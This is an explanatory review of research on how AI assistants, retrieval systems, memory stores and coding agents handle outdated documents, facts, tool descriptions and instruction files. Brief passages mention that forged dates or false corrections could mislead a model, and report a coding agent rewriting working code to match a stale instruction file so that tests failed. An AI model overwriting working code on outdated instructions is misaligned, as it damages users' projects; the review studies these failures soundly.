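Evidence from inside the models supports this. Ahmed and colleagues looked for the attention heads (small components that move information between positions in the text) through which the date affected the answer. They picked candidates using ten questions and tested them on ten others. The effect replicated for eight of ten heads in the larger Qwen and seven of fifteen in the larger Llama. The same heads also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models seem to use a general ability to compare quantities rather than a special mechanism for judging whether a document is out of date.

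The researchers asked the two small models whether each medical recommendation was still current. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations "superseded", but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen called 76 of the outdated ones "uncertain". The labels did little to improve either model's answers. Llama answered 53 of the questions correctly unaided, but it got 35 of those wrong when told to follow the outdated recommendation, even though it had labelled every one of those recommendations superseded. The labels and the answers came from separate prompts, so feeding the label into the answering prompt might work better.

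### Putting newer documents first

Another option is to remove the outdated document before the reader sees it. A *re-ranker* is a program that reorders search results using extra information. Ahmed and colleagues built a simple one that takes the top four results and gives each a score:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text has explicit wording about supersession

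Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. For every question, the collection held one current document and two outdated ones. The researchers measured poisoning in law and medicine, with ordinary search and then with the re-ranker.

| Subject and reader | Correct dates: before → after | No dates: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
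| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% → 56% | 60% → 57% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% → 53% | 49% → 51% |

With correct dates, poisoning fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and three of the four improvements were statistically significant. More than half of the answers were still wrong. Without dates, the gains were small and one result got slightly worse. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any subject, so it did worse than ordinary search. Forged dates would have the same effect.

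The formula may partly explain why the gains were modest. In a collection running from 1984 to 2024, a document from 2024 would score only 0.1 higher on recency than one from 2020, which adds 0.05 to its overall score. The two would tie if the older document's similarity to the question were 0.1 higher. In an earlier and more idealised trial, the researchers used a plain recency rule and gave the current document a correct date. Poisoning fell from 16 of 66 answers to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model.

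But always ranking the newest document first would cause errors too, since an old statute may still be in force and a new blog post may repeat abandoned advice. The re-ranker needs data on which document replaced which, and a publication date is only a rough substitute.

### How close are these tests to real documents?

Each "document" in the poisoning test is a single line. Ahmed and colleagues filled a template with a year and the action recommended by an official source. The old advice is genuine, but nobody publishes guidance in this form. A real clinical guideline has many pages of reasons, exceptions and references, and the publisher may have stamped "withdrawn" on the cover.

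This could bias the results in either direction. Old references and terminology might help a reader notice a document's age, in which case the one-line version exaggerates the danger. Or the reasons and references might make old advice more persuasive. The stamp on the cover may not help, since RAG software cuts documents into passages, and a passage from page 30 doesn't include the cover.

*HoH* used passages of ordinary Wikipedia prose, and outdated text made performance much worse there too, so the one-line format can't be the whole explanation. However, the old and new passages in *HoH* come from two versions of the same article and may differ by only a name or a number. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated material on the real web is much more varied. Neither experiment gave a model a complete superseded guideline or court ruling.

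The poisoning percentages also come from small samples. The comparison of 30% and 37% with 66% and 75% used only 51 and 53 questions. A language model graded the written answers. It matched the final human labels in 92.5% of 200 cases, but the two human graders had at first agreed with each other in only 76%. The experiment with two dates avoids this uncertainty about grading because the models chose between fixed options.

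The main test always supplies an outdated document and never a current one beside it, so the poisoning rate is not the share of answers that a working system gets wrong. How often a working system retrieves an outdated document without a current one depends on the collection, the search engine and the questions people ask.

### Outdated answers from public assistants

The best evidence on assistants in public use is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of them and a significant problem with accuracy in 20%.

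The study calls outdated information one of the most common issues but gives no separate figure for it. The 20% covers both invented details and outdated information, according to a press release from the EBU (2025). The share of outdated answers could still be higher than 20%, because the journalists could also mark an old source as a sourcing problem or rate an outdated detail as a minor error.

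The examples are more informative than the totals because they show that outdated answers arise in at least two ways. Sometimes the assistant repeated an old document. Asked what NATO does, Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, Copilot had accurately cited a Canadian news story from 2023. Sweden joined in 2024, which brought the membership to 32. Asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 and reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The delays of a few hours that Chen and colleagues measured in AI search services cannot explain the use of an article nearly twenty years old. The search step found an old page, and the language model presented its claims as current.

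In other cases, assistants gave outdated answers even though their sources were current. Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer. ChatGPT's cited source contained the correct information, and Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same reply. Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as only a possibility while citing a White House page that showed otherwise. The old information probably came from the models' weights. This is the reverse of poisoning, and it is surprising because models in the laboratory almost always followed a current document. One difference is that the laboratory document stated the answer in a single line, while the assistants had to find it in a full web page.

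A user can rarely tell which of these has happened, because the test described earlier, in which an engineer replaces the source and keeps the model, isn't possible from outside a commercial product. The assistants also seldom admitted doubt. Of 3,113 questions, including extra ones on local issues, they declined to answer only 17.

Assistants did especially badly on questions about fast-changing events. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The prompts may have contributed, because each one asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. This narrows the search and could push it towards older articles when that broadcaster has published little on the subject.

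There are signs of improvement. The BBC had run a smaller study on answers from December 2024, and on its own questions, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% (of 362 answers) to 25% (of 237) in six months. However, the BBC tested some paid versions in the first round and only free ones in the second. The assistants have also changed a great deal since the second round, when ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. The EBU and its members said in October 2025 that they were looking for ways to repeat the study regularly, but they do not appear to have published another round, so there is no comparable figure for the assistants of late 2026.

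## Why do search and memory systems keep returning replaced facts?

The agent's memory store described earlier holds both "the service runs on port 8000" and its replacement, "the service runs on port 8080". An engineer asks which port the service runs on.

As in a RAG system, the search ranks the notes by how closely their lists of numbers match the question's. The usual measure, *cosine similarity*, treats each list as an arrow and scores how closely two arrows align, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. The question and each note contain the words "service" and "port". The notes give different port numbers, 8000 and 8080, but the question contains neither because the engineer doesn't know the number. The notes therefore score almost the same, and small differences in wording, rather than the notes' dates, decide which comes first.

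Similarity does not separate new notes that contradict a stored note from those that restate it in other words, so an operator cannot rely on it to decide which old notes to replace as new ones arrive. Yadav found that contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original note, and restatements had 0.800. A contradiction may change only one word, such as 8000 to 8080, while a restatement may change most of them.

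The sample of 22 contradictions and 32 restatements is too small for the 0.012 difference to prove that contradictions are generally closer. The overlap is more informative, with contradictions ranging from 0.53 to 1.00 and restatements from 0.49 to 1.00, so no cut-off could separate them. Only 10 of the 15 pairs above the best cut-off Yadav tried were restatements. Yadav sells MemStrata, a memory store designed around this finding, so independent measurements matter.

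### How often the old version comes first

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) reports a larger test, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a company's owner. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. Murshed used 424 of them to tune the search methods and 468 to test them. A program wrote each version of a fact as a short sentence, added the sentences to the store in date order, and then queried the store for the current value, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan now rides for.

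With plain similarity search, the top result was out of date for 53% of the test questions. Nine in ten of the facts had only two versions, so picking a version at random would give roughly the same result.

Sorting by time helps, but it works worst on the facts that change most often. When the software took the two most similar sentences and put the newer one first, the top result was correct for 92.5% of questions. The gain was much smaller for the 45 facts with three or more versions, where the top result was correct 53% of the time, because the two most similar sentences may both be outdated.

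### Better search results, worse answers

Sorting results by time, newest first, moves the old version of a fact down the list but leaves it in the prompt. Murshed gave the top five results, without dates, to two language models, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the larger GLM-4.6. Sorting raised GLM's accuracy from 61% to 68% but lowered Qwen's from 56% to 33%. Qwen tended to repeat whichever version came last, which after sorting was an old one. Reversing the sorted results raised Qwen's accuracy to 70%.

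Murshed also compared two policies, one that kept all versions of each fact and one that kept only the latest. Both returned the same top sentence for all 468 questions, which rules out the top result as the source of any difference between them.

| Policy | Top result correct | Qwen, no dates | GLM, no dates | Qwen, dates shown | GLM, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every version | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
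| Keep only the latest | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the policies differed by 65.6 percentage points for Qwen and 29.5 for GLM, but an operator who checked only the top search result would have rated the policies equal. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the same harm in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* by replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete one. This cut one model's accuracy from 100% to 45% and a newer model's to 88%.

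In *StaleBench*, showing the year beside each sentence nearly closed the gap. The prompt contains both versions, so the model only has to pick the one with the later year. Dates alone barely helped in experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, but their prompts contained only the old advice. The short, uniform sentences in *StaleBench* probably help too, since the readers in *HoH* also had both versions and their dates and still made many mistakes. Dates can help only if the store returns them, and some stores don't.

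### Retiring the old fact when the new one arrives

The alternative is to settle the conflict when a fact is written, before anyone asks about it. MemStrata does this in four steps:

1. The software splits the new sentence into a subject, a relation and a value, here "the service", "runs on port" and "8080".
2. It looks for a current entry with the same subject and relation.
3. If it finds none, it stores the sentence as a new fact. If it finds the same value, it treats the sentence as a repeat. If it finds a different value, it closes the old entry's validity interval, records which entry replaced it and opens the new entry.
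4. When a question arrives, it searches only the entries whose intervals are still open.

If the migration took place on 1 June, the store would then contain these entries:

| Entry | Value | Valid from | Valid to | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | port 8000 | 10 January | 1 June | entry 2 |
| 2 | port 8080 | 1 June | open | none |

A question about the current port can now reach only entry 2. An engineer can still use entry 1 to find out which port an old program was using in March, although Yadav did not test such questions.

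Yadav tested the method on four sets of 20 to 30 software changes, such as renamed functions and new version numbers. When the model had to give an answer, it gave the replaced value for 15% to 40% of questions with ordinary search and 0% to 3% with MemStrata. These were easy cases, because the old and new sentences followed a template and differed only in the value. MemStrata matched about 97% of them correctly. It matched about 44% of messier sentences, though Yadav considered that test flawed and set it aside.

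*TEPA* (2026) supports the basic idea with a test on another set of simple updates. A store that replaced each old value with the latest one scored 89%, compared with 58% for a store that kept adding entries.

An operator could delete the old entry instead of closing it. Murshed found that deleting and closing gave equal accuracy when the store matched facts reliably. Closing took about twice the space, but it lets an operator undo a mistaken match and preserves the history for auditors.

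Keeping replaced facts helps only if the search leaves them out of answers about the present. Murshed found that the default search in Graphiti, an open-source memory system that marks replaced facts as invalid, ignored those marks. In a test with 150 facts, Graphiti made 157 invalidations for 179 replacements, but the top search result was correct for only 35% of questions, worse than plain similarity search. Ranking valid entries first raised this to 83% without changing the stored data.

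Mem0, another widely used memory system, lost the mechanism in an update. In version 0.1.118, a language model compared each incoming statement with the stored ones and could update or delete them. In version 2.0.11, the normal way of adding memories doesn't update or delete existing ones. Murshed gave both versions the two statements about Sagan's team. The older version kept only the current team, while the newer version kept both and ranked the old team first. Final answers changed less than this example suggests. In the 150-fact test, a reader answered 72% of questions correctly with the old version and 63% with the new one. A developer who upgraded would have seen no change in the documented interface.

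### Recognising the same fact under another name

A store can retire a fact only if it detects that the new sentence is about the same thing. But people usually give a full name once and then shorten it. A note might introduce the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard, and later notes might call him "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". Murshed compared several ways of matching sentences, first with full names throughout and then with later mentions shortened wherever the name had a usable short form, and measured how often the top search result was correct.

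| How the store matches sentences | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity above a cut-off | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of known short names | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Accuracy falls sharply with exact matching because "Ebrard" and "Marcelo Ebrard" are different strings, so the store opens a second entry and leaves the first one marked as current. Even perfect matching loses some accuracy, because a question that uses the full name may not retrieve an entry that contains only the short one. Also running the same name matcher on the question raised accuracy to 83.1% for the spelling method and 91.2% for the list of short names.

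These results are optimistic because the spelling method worked from a list of only the 468 subjects that the questions asked about. Its performance dropped when Murshed expanded the list to nearly 3,000 subjects. Spelling also doesn't help with some nicknames, such as "VR46" for the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi.

A language model can judge whether two sentences describe the same fact, but the results vary widely with the design. GLM-4.6, choosing among four candidates, scored 84.6% with full names and 45.9% with short ones. The right candidate was usually among the four, but the model mostly failed to link it to the new sentence. Murshed also tested ERASE, a method in which a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five stored facts nearest to a new one. Using GLM-4.6 on the 150-fact test, ERASE scored 95.3% with full names and 71.3% with short ones. With the smaller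 Qwen model, it deleted facts about people the new sentence did not mention, and for 13% of the facts no version remained in the search results.

*MEMOIR* (2026) proposes a more cautious design. The software uses similarity and a simple contradiction detector to find pairs of memories that may conflict. A language model then examines each pair from three angles before the software retires the older memory. The developers have not yet tested how often this prevents outdated answers in a large memory store.

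Late reports cause another kind of error. Suppose the note about port 8080 arrives first, and someone then imports an old file that mentions port 8000. A store that goes by order of arrival will mark the correct value as outdated. When Murshed reversed the order of the last two versions for a quarter of the facts, exact matching with full names fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. In those cases the store returned only the wrong value, so the reader had nothing to compare it with.

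Replacing an entry only when the incoming sentence had a later date prevented this loss, but the same rule scored 49% when the dates were scrambled. The distinction between valid time and transaction time therefore matters in practice, because a store that records only when a note arrived cannot distinguish a new fact from an old one that arrived late.

### Changes that nobody states

In all of these examples, someone eventually writes down the new value, but facts often change without anyone recording it. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work. Months later, they say that they broke a leg playing basketball and ask how to recover. They never mention cycling again, but an assistant that recommends a bike route the following week has missed the obvious implication that they can't ride.

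*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of this kind with 400 scenarios, each with an old remark and a newer one placed in a long history of unrelated conversations. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as with the broken leg and the commute.

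The researchers asked three questions about each scenario. In the first, they asked directly whether the old fact still held. In the second, they assumed it did, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as planning the week's commute, that a good assistant would answer differently after the change.

The best of the nine language models they tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Gemini's results varied widely with the question:

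| Question | Same fact changed | Dependent fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |

Gemini could usually identify the change when asked directly, but it rarely flagged the error when a user's request assumed the old situation. This matters because people's requests contain many assumptions.

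Adding a memory system helped little. LightMem was the best of the five existing systems tested. Its search found the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions, but LightMem still answered more than half of those incorrectly. When a new remark arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old memory for comparison, but it marked only 3.3% of those old memories for updating.

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, does more of this work when a remark arrives. It looks for memories in related areas of life, so news about health prompts a check of travel habits. A language model then decides whether to keep, retire or replace each memory, or to mark the current situation as unknown. GPT-4o mini scored 68.0% with CUPMem and 8.7% without it. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43% in the two halves of the test.

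Newer results are higher but not directly comparable. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the half of *STALE* about dependent facts and rewrites each scenario so that an agent is rejoining a team after an absence. Its software first lists events that might undermine each of the agent's memories, and a language model then checks each pair of memory and event. The system scored 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 52% to 54% with a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model.

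They also reimplemented MemStrata's replacement rule. Compared with a static baseline, it gained less than one point with Qwen and four with DeepSeek, and lost more than five with Gemini. This is to be expected from the design, because "broke a leg" and "cycles to work" have different subjects and relations, so the rule never compares them. CUPMem was more accurate than *TRACE* in a smaller comparison, but it processed about four times as much text.

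Some of the *STALE* scenarios have debatable answers. In one, a user who was used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat, and the expected conclusion is that they no longer live there. But they might be on holiday, so a careful assistant would ask. In the broken-leg scenario, the leg will heal, so a store that permanently closed the cycling entry would be out of date by the time the user was cycling again.

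### Spreading a change to dependent facts

If a store recorded which memories depend on which, it could follow those links whenever a fact changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested this approach. Suppose a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco. A language model identifies "lives in Sydney" as the outdated entry, and the software marks it "superseded" and follows the links from it. An assumption about the user's commute that relied on the old address becomes "needs verification", and a weekly plan that used the assumption becomes "historical only". Unconnected memories stay "active", even if they also mention Sydney. The software deletes nothing, and it favours different labels depending on whether a question is about the present or the past.

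PACMI also checks whether a question assumes a replaced fact and, if so, adds the old and new facts to the prompt. On 300 questions, it made 3 errors, while the strongest alternative made 29. The premise check accounts for most of this advantage, because accuracy fell from 99% to 83% without it. When PACMI didn't spread labels, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case contained only six old memories, so the model usually saw the new information anyway.

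The more serious limitation is that the researchers supplied the dependency links themselves. In real use, software would have to infer from a conversation that a dinner plan depends on a home address, and PACMI did not attempt this. The experiment did show a clear drawback of rewriting memories in place. A comparison system that did so got only 42% of questions about the past right, while PACMI got all of them right.

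Following every link can also invalidate too much. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated an assistant that saved yes-or-no conclusions drawn from stored facts. They later corrected the facts that had been wrong from the start. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. For example, if a delivery can go ahead when either of two warehouses has stock, learning that one is empty doesn't change the conclusion as long as the other has stock. This favours PACMI's "needs verification" label over retiring every dependent memory.

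However, accuracy was 90.7% on questions where a wrong conclusion was still in memory, and it rose to 99.6% after the researchers removed that conclusion.

Chae and colleagues also found that a store may not need a complete record of dependencies. They asked a language model to note only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these notes captured about half of the dependent conclusions but still reached at least 95% of those that needed repair. The same number of equally accurate links, chosen at random, reached about two-thirds of them. Links can be left out only when conclusions have more support than they need. In chains of lookups where each step needs the one before, every link mattered.

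Some systems save a language model's internal state after it has read a body of text, so the model doesn't have to reread the text for each question. The state stored for each word depends on the words before it, so when one fact changes, there is no separate entry that can be marked as outdated. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tried supplying corrections alongside the saved state of a small Llama model. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used a correction about a third of the time when there was only one, and less than a tenth of the time once 512 revisions had accumulated.

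The model used a correction for more than nine-tenths of the questions when the correction named the question it answered, but for only a tenth when it gave just a label and a value. The model adopted false corrections that named the question almost as readily as true ones, so this wording would also help an attacker. Shepard recommends rebuilding the saved state as often as its sources change and using corrections only in between. In these tests, the smallest rebuild that preserved accuracy took about half as much work as starting again.

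## What happens when a tool changes and its documentation does not?

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things a language model can't do by itself, such as sending an email or refunding a customer. The model normally doesn't see a tool's code. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, it works from the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that sets out the parameters the tool accepts (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). The agent's software puts these in the prompt. The model chooses a tool by its description and writes a call with a value for each parameter. The tool runs, and its output comes back to the model as text.

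A tool might be named "refund", with the description "returns money to a customer" and two parameters, "order" and "amount". These words are an external prior, and nothing guarantees that they match the program behind them. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) gives the example of a server (the program that offers the tools) whose published schema does not match the function that handles requests.

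### Loud and silent changes

Suppose the developers rename a refund tool's "amount" parameter to "refund_amount" and forget to update the documentation. The agent sends "amount", and the tool rejects the call with an error message. This is a *loud* change because the call fails. Now suppose the developers keep the name but switch the unit from dollars to cents. The agent requests a refund of 20, the customer receives 20 cents instead of $20, and the tool reports success. This is a *silent* change because the call succeeds but the result is different. An agent can often recover from a loud change by reading the error message, but after a silent one it has no reason to look for a problem.

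Even an improvement can be a silent change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, give the example of Python's sum() function, which has added decimal numbers more accurately since version 3.12. Summing ten copies of 0.1 used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1, which no longer matches totals that a company calculated and stored under the old version.

Many loud changes come with a grace period. The maintainers of a software library usually announce that a function is *deprecated*, meaning that people should stop using it, before they remove it. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes in 33 libraries. In 68.6% of cases, the old call still ran after the announcement. During that period, an agent with old documentation gets a normal and usually correct result,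 because the old function still does its old job. But by August 2025, the old definition had disappeared or the old call had stopped working in 753 of the 830 cases.

A function's definition isn't always removed from a library's source code in the same version that calls to it stop working. One function's definition was removed from SciPy, a scientific library, in version 1.8.0, but a compatibility mechanism kept the old call working. In Gensim, a library for analysing text, an old call stopped working in version 1.0.0, but its definition stayed in the code until 4.0.0. An operator who checks documentation by looking for each function in the source code would therefore get some answers wrong.

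### Changes to the interface alone

*Interface drift* means changes to a tool's name, description or parameters after deployment. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested it with tools whose behaviour stayed the same. They added outdated examples to the descriptions, renamed parameters, and gave the model extra tools with similar descriptions. They tested their main model, the small open Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 questions from DICE-BENCH, where the details of a request are scattered through a group conversation, and on 200 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

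On the DICE-BENCH questions, they also tried each change separately:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The extra tool caused most of the drop in accuracy. The first two effects may not be real, since accuracy also varied by a point between runs before any change.

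Outdated tool documentation can still cause failures. The model in this experiment always saw the current parameter names, even when an old example appeared beside them. An agent working from a saved copy of the old documentation would not see them, and its calls would fail. Adding a second tool left the existing description accurate but insufficient, because the model now had to tell two similar tools apart. Each DICE-BENCH question originally came with exactly one tool, so an agent that already has fifty tools may react differently to gaining one more.

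To repair the failures, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a validator, a simple program that compares each call with the tool's current schema. It checks that the call names an available tool, includes the required parameters and has the right structure. If something is wrong, the model gets a list of the errors and one chance to correct the call. If the model left out the tool's name, the software first prompts it to choose again from the available tools.

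With all three changes in place, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL, where the changes were more severe. Asking the model the same question again without the list of errors raised accuracy only to 72.7% and 61.0%. Some of the improvement is unrelated to drift, because about a third of the corrected answers on DICE-BENCH and a quarter on BFCL were to questions the model had got wrong even before the changes.

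The validator succeeded because nearly all the new mistakes were invalid or incomplete calls, which a program can detect without knowing the right answer. Across the two tests, the model answered 67 questions correctly before the changes and incorrectly afterwards, and 65 of those wrong answers were calls of this kind. The validator did less well on ordinary errors. Of all 85 wrong answers on DICE-BENCH after the changes, it let through 22, which were well-formed calls.

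Changing what a tool does causes errors of that second kind. When the refund tool switches from dollars to cents, 20 is still a valid number, so the validator passes the call. Chattopadhyay and colleagues deliberately kept the tools' behaviour fixed, so their result doesn't cover silent changes.

How much the repair helps also depends on the model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recovered only 1 of 11 such failures with Llama 4 Scout, which often left out the tool's name. GPT-4o mini, a stronger but also old model, hardly needed the repair, since the changes lowered its accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%. The changes were artificial, but they resemble most of the 11 real ones that the researchers examined in the change logs of Notion and Stripe, two companies whose software other programs often call. Six matched the simulated changes to descriptions and parameters, three resembled the addition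 of a similar tool, and two were larger restructurings that the experiment did not cover.

### Repairs that run but are wrong

When a team upgrades its software, it often asks a language model to adapt the programs that depended on the old version. *Accepted but Wrong* measures how many faulty repairs would pass the test a team runs before release. Chen and colleagues built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the SQLite database. In most tasks, a short program meets a requirement on the old version but needs a repair to meet it on the new one.

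The sum() example shows why the choice of test input matters. Suppose a program must match the old ledger, and someone tries to repair it by replacing sum() with fsum(), another Python function that adds precisely. The old and repaired programs both give 4 for a typical input such as 1.5 and 2.5, so testing only that input would not reveal that they give different totals for ten copies of 0.1.

In the main experiments, a repair was a choice from a menu of documented code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and identify the wrong ones with hidden tests. They then applied the release test to 52 of the tasks. With only typical inputs, the test let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, cut this to 6.5%. Both versions of the test blocked only 1% of the correct repairs. Wrong repairs were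 harder to catch when the change was silent. With typical inputs, the test let through 57% of them, compared with 30% for changes that cause an explicit error. The extra input cut these shares to 8% and 5%.

Running the old program on the old version gives the right answer for the extra input, so nobody has to work it out by hand. A person doesn't have to write the input either. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote up to three inputs per task without seeing the program, and these cut the share to 7.0%. Keeping only the inputs for which the model judged that the old output was still required raised the share to 15.7%, because this filter excluded many of the inputs that exposed the change.

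The 41% is a share of all the wrong options on menus that the researchers wrote, not the rate at which real repairs go wrong. It fell to 28% when they enlarged the menus, because most of the new options failed in obvious ways. A later experiment, in which models wrote whole programs, is a better guide to practice. The percentages below cover wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input.

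| Model | Wrong programs | Passed typical inputs | Also passed the release-note input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 52% | 11% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65 | 65% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71% | 48% |

GPT-5.6-luna made the fewest mistakes, but the extra input failed to expose nearly half of them. That figure is rough because it comes from 23 wrong programs across nine documented changes. A plausible explanation is that a stronger model avoids the obvious mistakes and leaves only subtle ones, which a single input is less likely to expose. Chen and colleagues found that the extra input reduced the wrong programs released from 8.2% to 5.8% of all the model's attempts. This modest gain still leaves a small number of wrong programs that nobody has a reason to suspect.

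### Current documentation, outdated model

The reverse can also happen, when the documentation is current but the model learned the old version in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries made after the models were trained. Each model had to write a short example using the changed function, sometimes with only a brief note about the change and sometimes with the full documentation as well.

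With the note alone, the models tried to use the new version in 75% of the examples, and the code ran in 43% of those. Full documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. Multiplying each pair gives a rough overall success rate of 32% with the note and 62% with the documentation. When the researchers also told the models to reason first and then check their own code, the share that ran rose from 66% to about 74%.

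Ashik and colleagues present this as a conflict between documentation and memory, and some of their results fit. Functions that stayed in place but changed in some detail, such as a parameter, were the hardest for the models. Even with full documentation, only 58% of those examples ran, compared with 77% for functions with a recommended replacement. But only 64% ran for entirely new functions, where a model has no old version to remember. And among the examples that failed to adopt a change under the best prompt, only 16% used the old function. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from general weakness at writing code. The models were small or old (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini), and current ones would probably do much better.

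The test also misses silent failures. An example counted as a success if it ran, whether or not its result was right.

An earlier benchmark, *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), did check results. Each of its 328 problems names a particular version of a library, and a solution must pass hidden tests on that version. For instance, a problem might ask for a chart drawn with Seaborn 0.13.0, a version of the plotting library that replaced one of the chart's parameters with two new ones. Most of the models tested had probably seen all the versions in training, so the hard part was using the right one. The best models of early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48% to 51% of the problems.

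Models did much better when they could run their code against one visible test and read the error. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 44% to 68%. This would be expected if loud changes are easier to correct than silent ones, because an error message shows the model that it has used the wrong version. Changes in behaviour were the rarest type in the benchmark, so it mostly tests loud changes.

Newer benchmarks are more realistic, but their scores still come from older models. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) specifies the versions of several libraries at once. The commercial models it tests, such as GPT-4.1 mini, are about as old as those in *GitChameleon 2.0*. All the models in the study did better at adapting an existing program than at writing one from scratch. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) runs the same 316 tasks with older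 and newer libraries, which separates the effect of the version from the difficulty of the task. For models from the second half of 2026, experiments with coding agents and the notes those agents read provide better evidence.

### Instruction files and skills

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI read an instruction file at the start of every session, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. It records how to build and test the project, where things are and which conventions to follow. A *skill* is a reusable procedure for one kind of task. According to *SoK*, a survey by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), a skill may consist of written instructions, code or both, and it specifies when to use the procedure and when to stop. People write both kinds of document about software that keeps changing.

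Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were added. An unchanged file can still be correct, so this figure doesn't measure how many files are out of date. They also cite a check by Treude and Baltes, which flagged possible references to missing code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 public repositories. The check finds only names that no longer exist, so it would miss instructions that are wrong in other ways, and some of the flagged references may be false alarms.

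Well-maintained projects have the problem too, though for shorter periods. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its skill files for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days. For 24 days, an instruction file for agents in OpenAI's Codex project called for updates to a document that no longer existed.

There is less evidence about tool descriptions. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) describes mismatches between what agents expect from MCP servers and what the servers support as common. But providers can write whatever they like in a description, and some descriptions were never accurate, so the frequency of mismatches doesn't show how often descriptions go out of date.

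Xu and Wu tested what agents do when the file and the code conflict. They built 40 small projects in which the file specifies one convention and all the existing code uses another, such as print statements instead of a logging system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

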